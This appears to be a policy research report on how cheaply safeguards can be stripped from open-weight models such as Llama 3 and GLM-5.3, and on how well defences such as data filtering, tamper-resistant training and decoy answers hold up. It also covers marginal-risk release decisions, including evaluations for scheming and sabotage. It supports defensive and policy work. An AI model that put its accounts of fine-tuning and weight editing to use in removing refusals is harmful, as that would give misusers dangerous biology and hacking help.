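The cost of removing safeguards from a leading open-weight model fell from a couple of hundred dollars to a few dollars, then rose to a few thousand. Toh and Jain's figure of a few hundred dollars, based on research on Llama 2, is about a hundred times too high for Llama 3 70B and several times too low for GLM-5.3. If the cost per billion weights were the same for Kimi K3 as for GLM-5.3, fully removing K3's remaining refusals would cost about $4,500 to $16,400, but this is an extrapolation from a single case.

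A developer should also expect the cost to fall after release. Llama 2's weights did not change between 2023 and 2024, so anyone who still had them could use the newer methods. The cost measured on the day of release is therefore closer to a maximum than to an average over the years people will have the model.

### Removal as a share of training cost

Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the computing time needed to train it. Volkov calculates that training the 65-billion-parameter model took more than 116 processor-years, or about a million processor-hours. The estimated 223 processor-hours for modifying it are about 0.02 percent of that.

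The share for GLM-5.3 has to be estimated. The article on GLM-5 reports 28.5 trillion text fragments of training data, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for a modern data-centre chip, would need 4.75 million hours, which would cost $9.5 million at the $2 an hour implied by Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's 2,200 hours are about 0.05 percent of that time, and a practiced team's 600 hours are about 0.01 percent.

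The estimate leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the later training that turned GLM-5 into GLM-5.3. Including them would make the share smaller. Even if the processors cost a fifth as much to run as assumed, the share would be under 0.3 percent.

In theory, the cost of removal as a share of training cost should shrink as models grow. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the number of weights (*N*) and the amount of training text (*D*) both rise, and training cost rises faster than *N*. The amount of data used for removal stays the same, so the cost of removal rises only with *N*. The estimates above do not show this clearly, because Anthropic was doing the job for the first time.

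Comparing the cost of removing safeguards with the cost of training the model can mislead, since most of the training money goes toward capabilities, not safety. A comparison with the cost of building the safeguards would be more informative, but developers do not publish that cost. Volkov notes that Meta employs hundreds of people to assess its models' answers during safety training, which suggests that building safeguards also costs far more than removing them.

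### What a stripped copy can do at different sizes

Removing the safeguards from a larger model costs more, but it also yields a more capable model. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much more capable by calculating the safety gap for Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. To measure compliance, they had one AI model write 283 open-ended questions on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on hacking, and another judge the answers. To measure accuracy, they used a published set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions.

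They removed safeguards in two ways, by fine-tuning and by editing the weights directly. The table gives the resulting biology scores out of 100. Each score is compliance times accuracy, calculated from their figures and rounded after subtraction.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | Gap | After direct editing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 33 | 32 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 47 | 45 | 56 | 54 |
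| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 53 | 53 | 73 | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 64 | 49 | 81 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 68 | 65 | No good copy | – |

With fine-tuning, the gap grows from 21 points in the smallest model to 59 in the largest for chemistry, and from 20 to 51 for hacking. Removing Meta's safeguards barely changed the models' accuracy, so the safeguards had been blocking answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

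Because models can guess, multiple-choice scores understate how much knowledge grows with model size. Accuracy in biology rises from 57 percent in the smallest Llama model to 85 percent in the largest. After a standard correction for guessing, the rise is from 43 to 80 percent. In chemistry, corrected accuracy rises from 20 to 64 percent.

The gap does not always grow with model size. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than Llama 3.1 8B, even though its stripped copy scores higher, because the original 70B model already complied with 18 percent of the biology requests. The other original models complied with 3 percent or fewer. If direct editing had worked as well on the 405B model as on the 70B model, the 405B model's gap would have been about 82 points, the largest of any model.

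The Qwen models show the same pattern more strongly. With direct editing, the biology gap grows from about 10 points at 1.5 billion weights to 65 at 72 billion. Only 22 points of that growth arose because the larger stripped copies knew more and were slightly more compliant. The other 33 arose because Alibaba's larger models refused more as released. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74 percent of harmful biology requests as released, and fine-tuning made it less useful for those requests, so its gap after fine-tuning was negative.

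A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore look at the score of the stripped copy, which rises steadily with size in both families. The gap between the original's score and the stripped copy's shows how far a test of the original would understate what a misuser could get. For most of the Llama models, such a test would miss almost all of it, because the originals scored between 0 and 3 whatever their size.

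Dombrowski and colleagues describe their score as a proxy, and it could be wrong in either direction. If a model is less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in the test, the score is too high. FAR.AI, which built the toolkit, notes in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that the software offers only two kinds of removal and small datasets, so a more thorough attempt might produce a higher score. Two model families are also too few to establish a general rule.

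The score also leaves little room to tell later models apart, because the stripped 70B model already gets 81 out of 100. It doesn't cover long tasks, on which GLM-5.3 pulled ahead of its predecessor in Anthropic's hacking tests.

Lost capability, one part of the removal cost, seems to fall as models grow. Dombrowski and colleagues asked the models harmless trivia questions and had an AI judge rate the answers. After fine-tuning, the smallest Llama model's rating dropped from 80 to 58 percent, and the largest model's from 97 to 92 percent. Direct editing lowered the Llama models' ratings by no more than 2 points at any size where it worked. Removing safeguards from larger models thus takes more processor time but reduces their capability less.

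### How soon stripped copies appear

Volkov reports that a high-quality copy of Llama 3 70B with its safeguards removed was online 20 days after the model's release. Vonk puts the delay for modified versions of GLM-5.3, a model about ten times as large, at a matter of days. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and a copy that appears quickly may be a poor one. The researcher who worked on Kimi K2.5 noted in early 2026 that the largest copies made with one popular automated tool were about a fifth the size of Kimi K2.5 and still refused about 30% of requests.

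Even so, the delay is short compared with the time testing takes. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out in late August. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, and Anthropic published its own on September 29. By the time outsiders had a reliable estimate of the cost of removal, people had been able to download modified copies for weeks without removing the safeguards themselves.

Once somebody has removed a model's safeguards, the model's size does little to slow the spread of the modified version, because people who already have the original may need to download only the changes. Volkov found that the changes to Llama 3 fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which others could add to their own copies.

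Fine-tuning sometimes removes a model's safeguards by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples with only harmless answers, as a company adapting a model might. Compliance with harmful biology requests rose from 0 to 86 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 3 to 77 percent in Llama 3.1 405B. Stanford HAI reports the same tendency with popular public datasets, though the effect was weaker than with deliberately harmful data. In these cases, removing the safeguards costs the company nothing beyond what it was already spending, and a model without safeguards can reach the public even though nobody meant to make one.

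### Whether AI agents lower the skill needed

Experience greatly reduces the cost. Anthropic estimates that a practiced team would spend about a quarter of what Anthropic spent, and the Kimi K2.5 researcher guesses that repeating the work would also take about a quarter of the original cost. An AI agent that gave a beginner the same know-how could in principle cut the beginner's costs by as much.

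The surge in stripped models after November 2025 suggests that ready-made tools already replace some of the skill needed to remove safeguards. But a tool built for familiar designs can fail on a new one. The Kimi K2.5 researcher expected the popular automated tool to need substantial work before it could handle that model. AI agents are useful for this kind of programming task.

The researcher relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. It handled outright errors well but was poor at detecting waste, such as slow steps on machines that cost $18 an hour, and the researcher did not think it could have finished the project alone. The researcher also had a technical background, so the case does not show what a complete novice could do. Agents have since improved, so the result probably understates the help available at the end of 2026.

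Agents do not remove the need for hardware, which accounts for most of what a misuser spends with the largest models. They also do not make users want to remove safeguards if they had no reason to before. Researchers could test the effect of agents directly by giving beginners the same model and budget, letting half of them use an agent, and comparing how many in each group end up with a working copy of the model without safeguards.

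## Whether removal can be made expensive

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Tamper resistance is how much effort someone who has the weights would need to remove a safeguard. Researchers usually measure it in training steps, which are single adjustments of the weights, or in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

The cost of removing safeguards depends mainly on whether the model already has the knowledge a misuser wants. If a model was trained on thousands of virology papers and then trained to refuse questions about viruses, the knowledge is still in its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning is often only a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Undoing that fine-tuning has cost at most a few thousand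 dollars. If the model was never trained on the papers, the misuser also has to find suitable text, train the model on it and check that the answers are right.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make its refusals harder to remove. In one method, TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model to comply with harmful requests. After each simulation, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the altered copy would still refuse. In another method, SEAM, the developer tries to train the model so that fine-tuning it towards harmful answers also damages its general ability, which would leave the misuser with a compliant but useless copy.

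*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that many published defences meant to make safeguards harder to remove fail against simple attacks. Inventors also tend to overrate their defences. According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, they often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the most that independent testers have confirmed is several hundred.

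Unlearning goes further and tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. It has proved similarly fragile, apparently because training spreads knowledge through the weights, which makes specific knowledge hard to remove.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Pretraining data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject before the model's main training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known test of it. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. A program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of those in the main training stage. In the final stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents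 that the search had flagged. The classifier needed less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored at chance on questions about hazardous biology that did not list possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the subject by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about it. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training had withstood.

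Filtering also withstood fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which left the models with no more knowledge of hazardous biology than before. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence added after training that disrupts a model's internal processing on forbidden subjects. This is a practical advantage for filtering, because companies that adapt open-weight models often weaken refusals without meaning to.

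A filter can also remove single words and phrases, which spares the harmless parts of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth, a much weaker effect. When asked ordinary health questions, the filtered models often wrote nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

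Developers can still train a filtered model to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that models filtered word by word learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, without refusing more ordinary questions. Models filtered document by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### What the resistance is worth in dollars

Training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the rule of thumb for training computation. At the processor speed and price used earlier for GLM-5.3, that takes about nine hours and costs about $18. Failed runs and inefficient software might raise that to $200. By the same arithmetic, the several hundred steps that earlier defences withstood would cost about a dollar on a model of this size.

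O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the training data to be the larger obstacle. The dataset they drew on cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its test questions, and they suggest that someone who wanted to misuse a model might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help. A dangerous dataset could be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless one. But nobody has measured how good the data must be, and, as with removing refusals, one person can pay for the work and share the result.

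Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering. They removed the most strongly medical documents, 20 percent of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The costs in the table use the same assumptions as above.

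| Defence | Tokens needed, 113 million weights | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion weights | Processor cost for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 cents |
| Filtering words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 | 0.2 cents |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.1 cents |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 2 cents |

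Suppression made attacking the larger model 20 times as expensive as filtering alone did, but this raised the cost only from a tenth of a cent to 2 cents. These figures are not directly comparable with the $18 for *Deep Ignorance*, because the test used by Glarou and Jaggi is probably easier for the attacker to pass. A model can probably learn to predict the wording of medical articles sooner than it can learn to answer questions about them.

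How resistance changes with model size matters more than the cost of removing safeguards from a small model. The largest model in the table has nine times as many weights as the smallest, and undoing its defence costs about seven times as much with document filtering alone and nearly fifty times as much with suppression. If the trend for suppression continued up to 750 billion weights, the cost would reach about $2,000. A model that size would be 700 times larger than the largest tested, so the extrapolation shows only that even favourable scaling might not make removal expensive. Without any improvement in resistance, fine-tuning a model with 750 billion active weights on 305 million tokens would cost about $1,900.

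Rathi and Radford's results were less favourable, because larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover what the filter had removed. Filtering's resistance to fine-tuning declined more slowly with model size than unlearning's did, and at 1.8 billion weights the strictest word-level filter took 13 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning.

### Virology, hacking and supplied documents

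Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is confined to a small, recognisable set of documents. Thinking Machines argues that this is true of a good deal of biology. Protocols, conditions and reagents come from experiments, and a model learns them from particular papers instead of working them out. Filtering out those papers can therefore remove the knowledge without affecting most other subjects. The company concedes that a capable enough model might work out some of what is missing.

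Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills. A model that can find bugs to fix can also find bugs to exploit, and it learns both from ordinary code. Removing everything that teaches this would remove much of what makes the model good at programming.

A model can also gain the skill after its original training text has been filtered. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the fine-tuning that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 improved coding and multi-step computer work, and that the resulting model was also better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Filtering the original training text would not have affected that fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists hacking among the abilities for which it is still unclear how much filtering helps.

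Filtering training data does little against harms that depend more on a model's compliance than on rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained on text that other researchers had filtered to remove toxic material, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. Fraud, for example, mostly requires fluent, persuasive writing, an ability no developer would want to remove. Results also vary within the sciences. *Open Technical Problems* reviews 2025 work in which Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

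A user can also give the model the missing documents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied documents used together.

This limits filtering most where the information is easy to find, especially if the model can search the web. It matters less where someone misusing the model doesn't know which document to look for, or where the answer requires combining information from many papers. The experiment made the task easy by supplying a passage that contained the answer. A person planning an attack would have to find the passages first, and a model without background knowledge may be poor at recognizing which ones are relevant.

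### Answers a misuser cannot trust

A developer who expects someone to remove the refusals could also try to make the stripped copy unreliable. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) applies an old idea from computer security, in which defenders plant fake files for intruders to steal. During training, the developer simulates removing the refusals and teaches the altered model to give fluent answers with a critical detail wrong. Other training keeps the released model's behaviour close to normal, so it still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones correctly.

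Russinovich tested the defence on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven of the models met the success criteria set in advance. After their refusals were removed, 51 to 90 percent of their answers contained an error that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in copies of the same models that had their refusals removed but lacked the defence.

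This defence lowers the chance of success in the formula for when misuse pays, rather than raising the cost of removal. The gang in the earlier invented example expected to gain $100,000 from an attack that cost about $65,000 with a shared stripped copy. If wrong answers halved its chance of success, the expected gain would fall to $50,000, and the gang would not attack. Sharing the copy would not help, because everyone who downloaded it would get the same unreliable answers.

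The protection is incomplete. For one model, comparing repeated answers recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of the test requests, and the rate was considerably higher for some other models. The defence fails if the developer has already published an undefended version, and Russinovich does not claim that it stops someone with an independent source of correct information. Wrong answers can also be dangerous, since an altered chemical procedure might injure the person who follows it or their neighbours. The paper does not solve the problem of designing safe errors. If a company removed refusals by accident, its staff might get false answers about hazardous materials with no warning that they were false.

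### How expensive is expensive enough

No single dollar figure makes a safeguard strong enough, because a misuser can always do something else. They might use another open-weight model, trick a hosted one, hire an expert or give up on AI. A misuser will pay to remove a safeguard only if

*R* < *V*₁ − *V*₂

where *R* is the removal cost, *V*₁ is what the stripped model would be worth to them and *V*₂ is what their next-best option is worth after its own costs.

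Suppose a stripped copy of a new model would be worth $50,000 to a criminal group, and an older open-weight model that anyone can already use without refusals would be worth $42,000. The group would pay up to $8,000 to remove the new model's safeguards. If removal cost $9,000, the group would use the older model. Raising the cost to $1 million would achieve nothing more, since the group would still have help worth $42,000. But if the older model were worth only $5,000, removal would have to cost more than $45,000 to deter the group. Safeguards therefore need to be most expensive to remove when a model is far ahead of the alternatives, because that is when a group gains the most by removing them.

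For hacking, the next-best option is already good. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards, can build complete software attacks without human help. If a developer released a similarly capable model with a nearly unbreakable safeguard, attackers would use GLM-5.3 instead. For biology, NIST reports that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive questions than the American models NIST compared it with. That makes GLM-5.2 a candidate for the next-best option, although a model that answers more questions does not necessarily answer them well.

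Misusers also differ in their next-best option. A state may have its own model, but an amateur may have nothing better than other open-weight models. If those models are poor, a safeguard that takes a few thousand dollars and some expertise to break might be enough against an amateur.

The cost of training a comparable model from scratch is the upper limit on useful tamper resistance, since nobody would pay more than that to undo the protection on an existing model. By the rule of thumb, this limit is about $32,000 in processor time for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. For a model the size of GLM-5.3, it is millions of dollars. The limit falls as hardware and training methods improve.

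The cost of breaking a released safeguard also falls over time. At the slower rate Volkov predicted, it halves every year, so a safeguard would have to cost $80,000 to break at release to still cost $10,000 three years later. At the faster rate, a tenfold fall each year, it would have to cost $10 million at release.

### Whether defences can keep up

The case for investing is strongest for filtering, because it is cheap for the developer and means a misuser needs expertise, which amateurs lack, as well as processor time. Filtering also survives accidental fine-tuning and combines well with other defences. The field is young, and a single project improved on earlier results more than tenfold. *Open Technical Problems* argues that since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, defences should aim to make removal sufficiently burdensome. A delay of a year or two could be valuable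 if governments and laboratories used it to improve screening for dangerous materials or to prepare vaccines.

Removal may stay cheap even if defences improve, because progress on almost everything else helps the attacker. Processor time gets cheaper, AI agents supply engineering skill, and more capable models may need less text to relearn a subject. The best measured defences still cost between a few cents and perhaps $200 in processor time to undo, in tests that used small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Raising those costs tenfold would be impressive as research but would make little difference to a criminal.

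Defences also need wide adoption. If one developer filters out virology and its competitors do not, misusers will choose a competitor's model. Even if every developer began filtering now, the unfiltered models already released would remain available, so filtering could withhold only the abilities that future models would add. Those could still be substantial if future models are much better at biology than today's.

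Partial success could also make developers overconfident. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since written of wanting to use it as a case study in how to keep well-intentioned safety research from doing more harm than good. The work could do harm, for example, if a developer took resistance to 10,000 training steps as sufficient reason to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

Present evidence gives developers good reason to filter specialised biology out of the training data for models they intend to publish, but little to rely on tamper resistance against anyone with money and expert help. They have to decide on filtering early, because a developer that discovers a gap in its filter after training may have to retrain the model from scratch. A developer that builds on an older model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, also inherits whatever that model learned.

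## Marginal risk and the choice of what to compare with

If a developer cannot count on its safeguards surviving release, it has to ask how much a copy of the model without them would add to the help misusers can already get. This added help is the marginal risk of the release. The baseline is the set of existing models and tools that the developer compares the model with.

### Six steps, applied to one threat

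*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of an open model, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. An assessor applies the steps to each threat separately. The table summarises how Kapoor and colleagues applied them in February 2024 to attackers who use a model to search software for flaws.

| Step | Question | Answer in February 2024 |
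|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious: attackers have long had automated tools, and need only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Defenders run the same tools first, pay people who report flaws, and layer their protections |
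| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt to whatever is new? | Largely: models also improve defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | Defenders losing their lead in tools or failing to invest, or better models favouring attackers |

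Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion is now out of date, because Fasano and colleagues found in 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks without human help. Kapoor and colleagues wrote down their assumptions in the sixth step, so a later reader can tell which parts of the analysis need redoing.

The same steps gave a very different result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open image models let non-experts make them, and many of the models run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. They thought it was too late to stop the models spreading, and recommended acting against people who distribute the images or the models tailored to make them.

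"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its six-step framework for assessing marginal risk and found six incomplete. The studies' warnings may still have been right, but the studies did not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk of misuse. The paper acknowledges that its framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and covers only threats that have already been identified.

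### Where the removal cost enters

How much the removal cost matters depends on the baseline. What a release adds for a misuser is roughly

(*V*₁ − *R*₁) − (*V*₂ − *R*₂)

where *V*₁ is what the new model's help is worth to them, *R*₁ is what it costs to get past its safeguards, and *V*₂ and *R*₂ are the same quantities for the best existing option. In the invented examples below, the new model's help is worth $50,000.

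| Best existing option | New model, after costs | Existing option, after costs | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model worth $45,000; either model costs $4,000 to strip | $46,000 | $41,000 | $5,000 |
| Open model worth $45,000; either model costs $40,000 to strip | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Closed model worth $50,000, but $30,000 to get past its provider; new model costs $4,000 to strip | $46,000 | $20,000 | $26,000 |
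| The same closed model; new model costs $25,000 to strip | $25,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

When the alternative is an open model whose safeguards are just as easy to remove, the removal cost doesn't affect the comparison, and only the difference in capability matters. The same is true if someone has already shared copies of both models with the safeguards removed. When the alternative is an equally capable closed model, only the difference in safeguards matters.

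Misusers will choose whichever existing option is best for them. If both the older open model and the closed model in the table were available, they would choose the open one, which is worth $41,000 after costs. The release would add only $5,000 to that. As with tamper resistance, the removal cost matters most for a model that is well ahead of every other open-weight model.

Comparing only the capabilities of open and closed models can understate the risk of an open release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open releases that exceed the best closed models. But a release that only matched the best closed model could still add a great deal of risk, because it would offer the same capability without the provider's filters and account bans. Kapoor and colleagues give the opposite warning, that closed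 models are not automatically safe, so an assessor has to examine how well their safeguards work.

### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

OpenAI applied an absolute test and a marginal test before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025. The absolute test was whether malicious fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The marginal test was how the model compared with existing open models in biology.

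In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars. This budget is hundreds of times the cost of removing refusals alone. It is in the same range as the cost of training gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless assumed that the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch.

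OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. It also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist material and practice in searching the web, and another on 264 hacking-competition challenges. For comparison, it tested its own closed model, o3, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

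The table combines the biology results from Wallace and colleagues with the expert scores in OpenAI's model card.

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | Level with Kimi K2 |
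| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Clearly ahead |

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on practical know-how and trailed it on the other tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on practical know-how. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of the model. Either way, the gap between open and closed models was small.

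The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. On professional-level challenges, the retrained model scored 3 points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live system would probably be detected. The original model had never refused on these tests, so removing its refusals made no difference. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, which later models could overcome without any training in hacking.

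OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On the marginal test, Wallace and colleagues said the release might add a small amount of biological capability, but they did not think it would significantly advance the frontier. They say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

The baseline changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran further biology tests, found the retrained model 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with its retrained model, so their release had reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b.

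The comparison was cautious in one respect, since OpenAI compared a retrained, worst-case gpt-oss-120b with ordinary versions of its open competitors, which could presumably also have improved with retraining. But Wallace and colleagues considered only test scores, and acknowledged that models may also differ in how easy they are to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger, so its release gave some people who could not run those models access to similar capabilities. For biology, OpenAI also compared the model with a version of o3 that does not refuse, which assumes that getting past the provider's safeguards takes no money or effort.

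METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It could propose only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met, but not its request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Without those thresholds, outsiders cannot check the absolute result, though they can check the marginal one by testing the open models themselves.

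### Thinking Machines' decision on Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, on July 15, 2026. The company did not consider Inkling one of the most capable models, so it mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add materially to the risk from open models that people could already download.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling internally in three areas. It checked what the model knew about weapons and hacking and whether the model could apply that knowledge. It made a broad set of harmful requests, including some in which the model could use software tools. It also tried harmful prompts in text, images and audio, in 17 languages, alongside harmless prompts that looked similar. In all three areas, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

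Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tested hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

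They found no capability in Inkling that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models made possible. They also did not find its safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. The fine-tuned version performed about as well as existing open models and gave no new help. The study was narrower than OpenAI's because Thinking Machines describes training only for compliance, while OpenAI also trained its model to be better at biology and hacking. The Thinking Machines study therefore estimates what a copy without safeguards could do on the day of release, but not what an attacker with specialist data could train it to do.

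Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. General test scores support the claim that people could already download stronger models. The *Inkling Model Card* (Thinking Machines, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 percent on command-line tasks, compared with 63.8 percent for Inkling, and 62.1 percent on a difficult programming test, compared with 54.3 percent. But the card gives no scores for biology or hacking. Willison (2026), in his blog post *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

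Thinking Machines does not believe that staying behind the frontier is enough. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and audio, or the ease of customising and running it, could make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use. Outsiders would struggle to check this for audio because the card has no audio scores for other open models.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the 276-billion-parameter model needed more testing and that the company released its weights only on July 30. By then the baseline had changed again, because the weights of the much larger Kimi K3 had come out three days earlier.

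### How the baseline changes the answer

Both companies compared their models with open models available at the time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and the state of the world at an earlier date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes modern AI.

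Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, 10 percent with the best existing open model and 11 percent with a new one. The new model adds 1 percentage point compared with the best existing open model, and 9 compared with a world without modern AI. A developer deciding whether to release it needs the 1-point figure, because withholding the model would not remove the other 8 points. The 9-point increase and the 11 percent total are relevant to a government deciding whether laboratories need stricter controls on dangerous materials.

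*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also points out that a company has to decide whether to include its own earlier models in the baseline. If it does, each release makes the next one look safer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open release against the same developer's previous one.

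### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one that nobody approved. Suppose misuse of AI causes 100 serious incidents a year, and every developer may release a model that raises the current number by at most 5 percent.

| Releases so far | Incidents a year | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5 |
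| 5 | 128 | 6 |
| 10 | 163 | 8 |
| 20 | 265 | 13 |

If a rule lets each release raise the existing level of risk by up to 5 percent, ten releases at that limit raise it by 63 percent. The permitted absolute increase grows with each release, because earlier releases have already raised the starting level. If each release instead added 5 percent of the original level, ten would still raise it by 50 percent.

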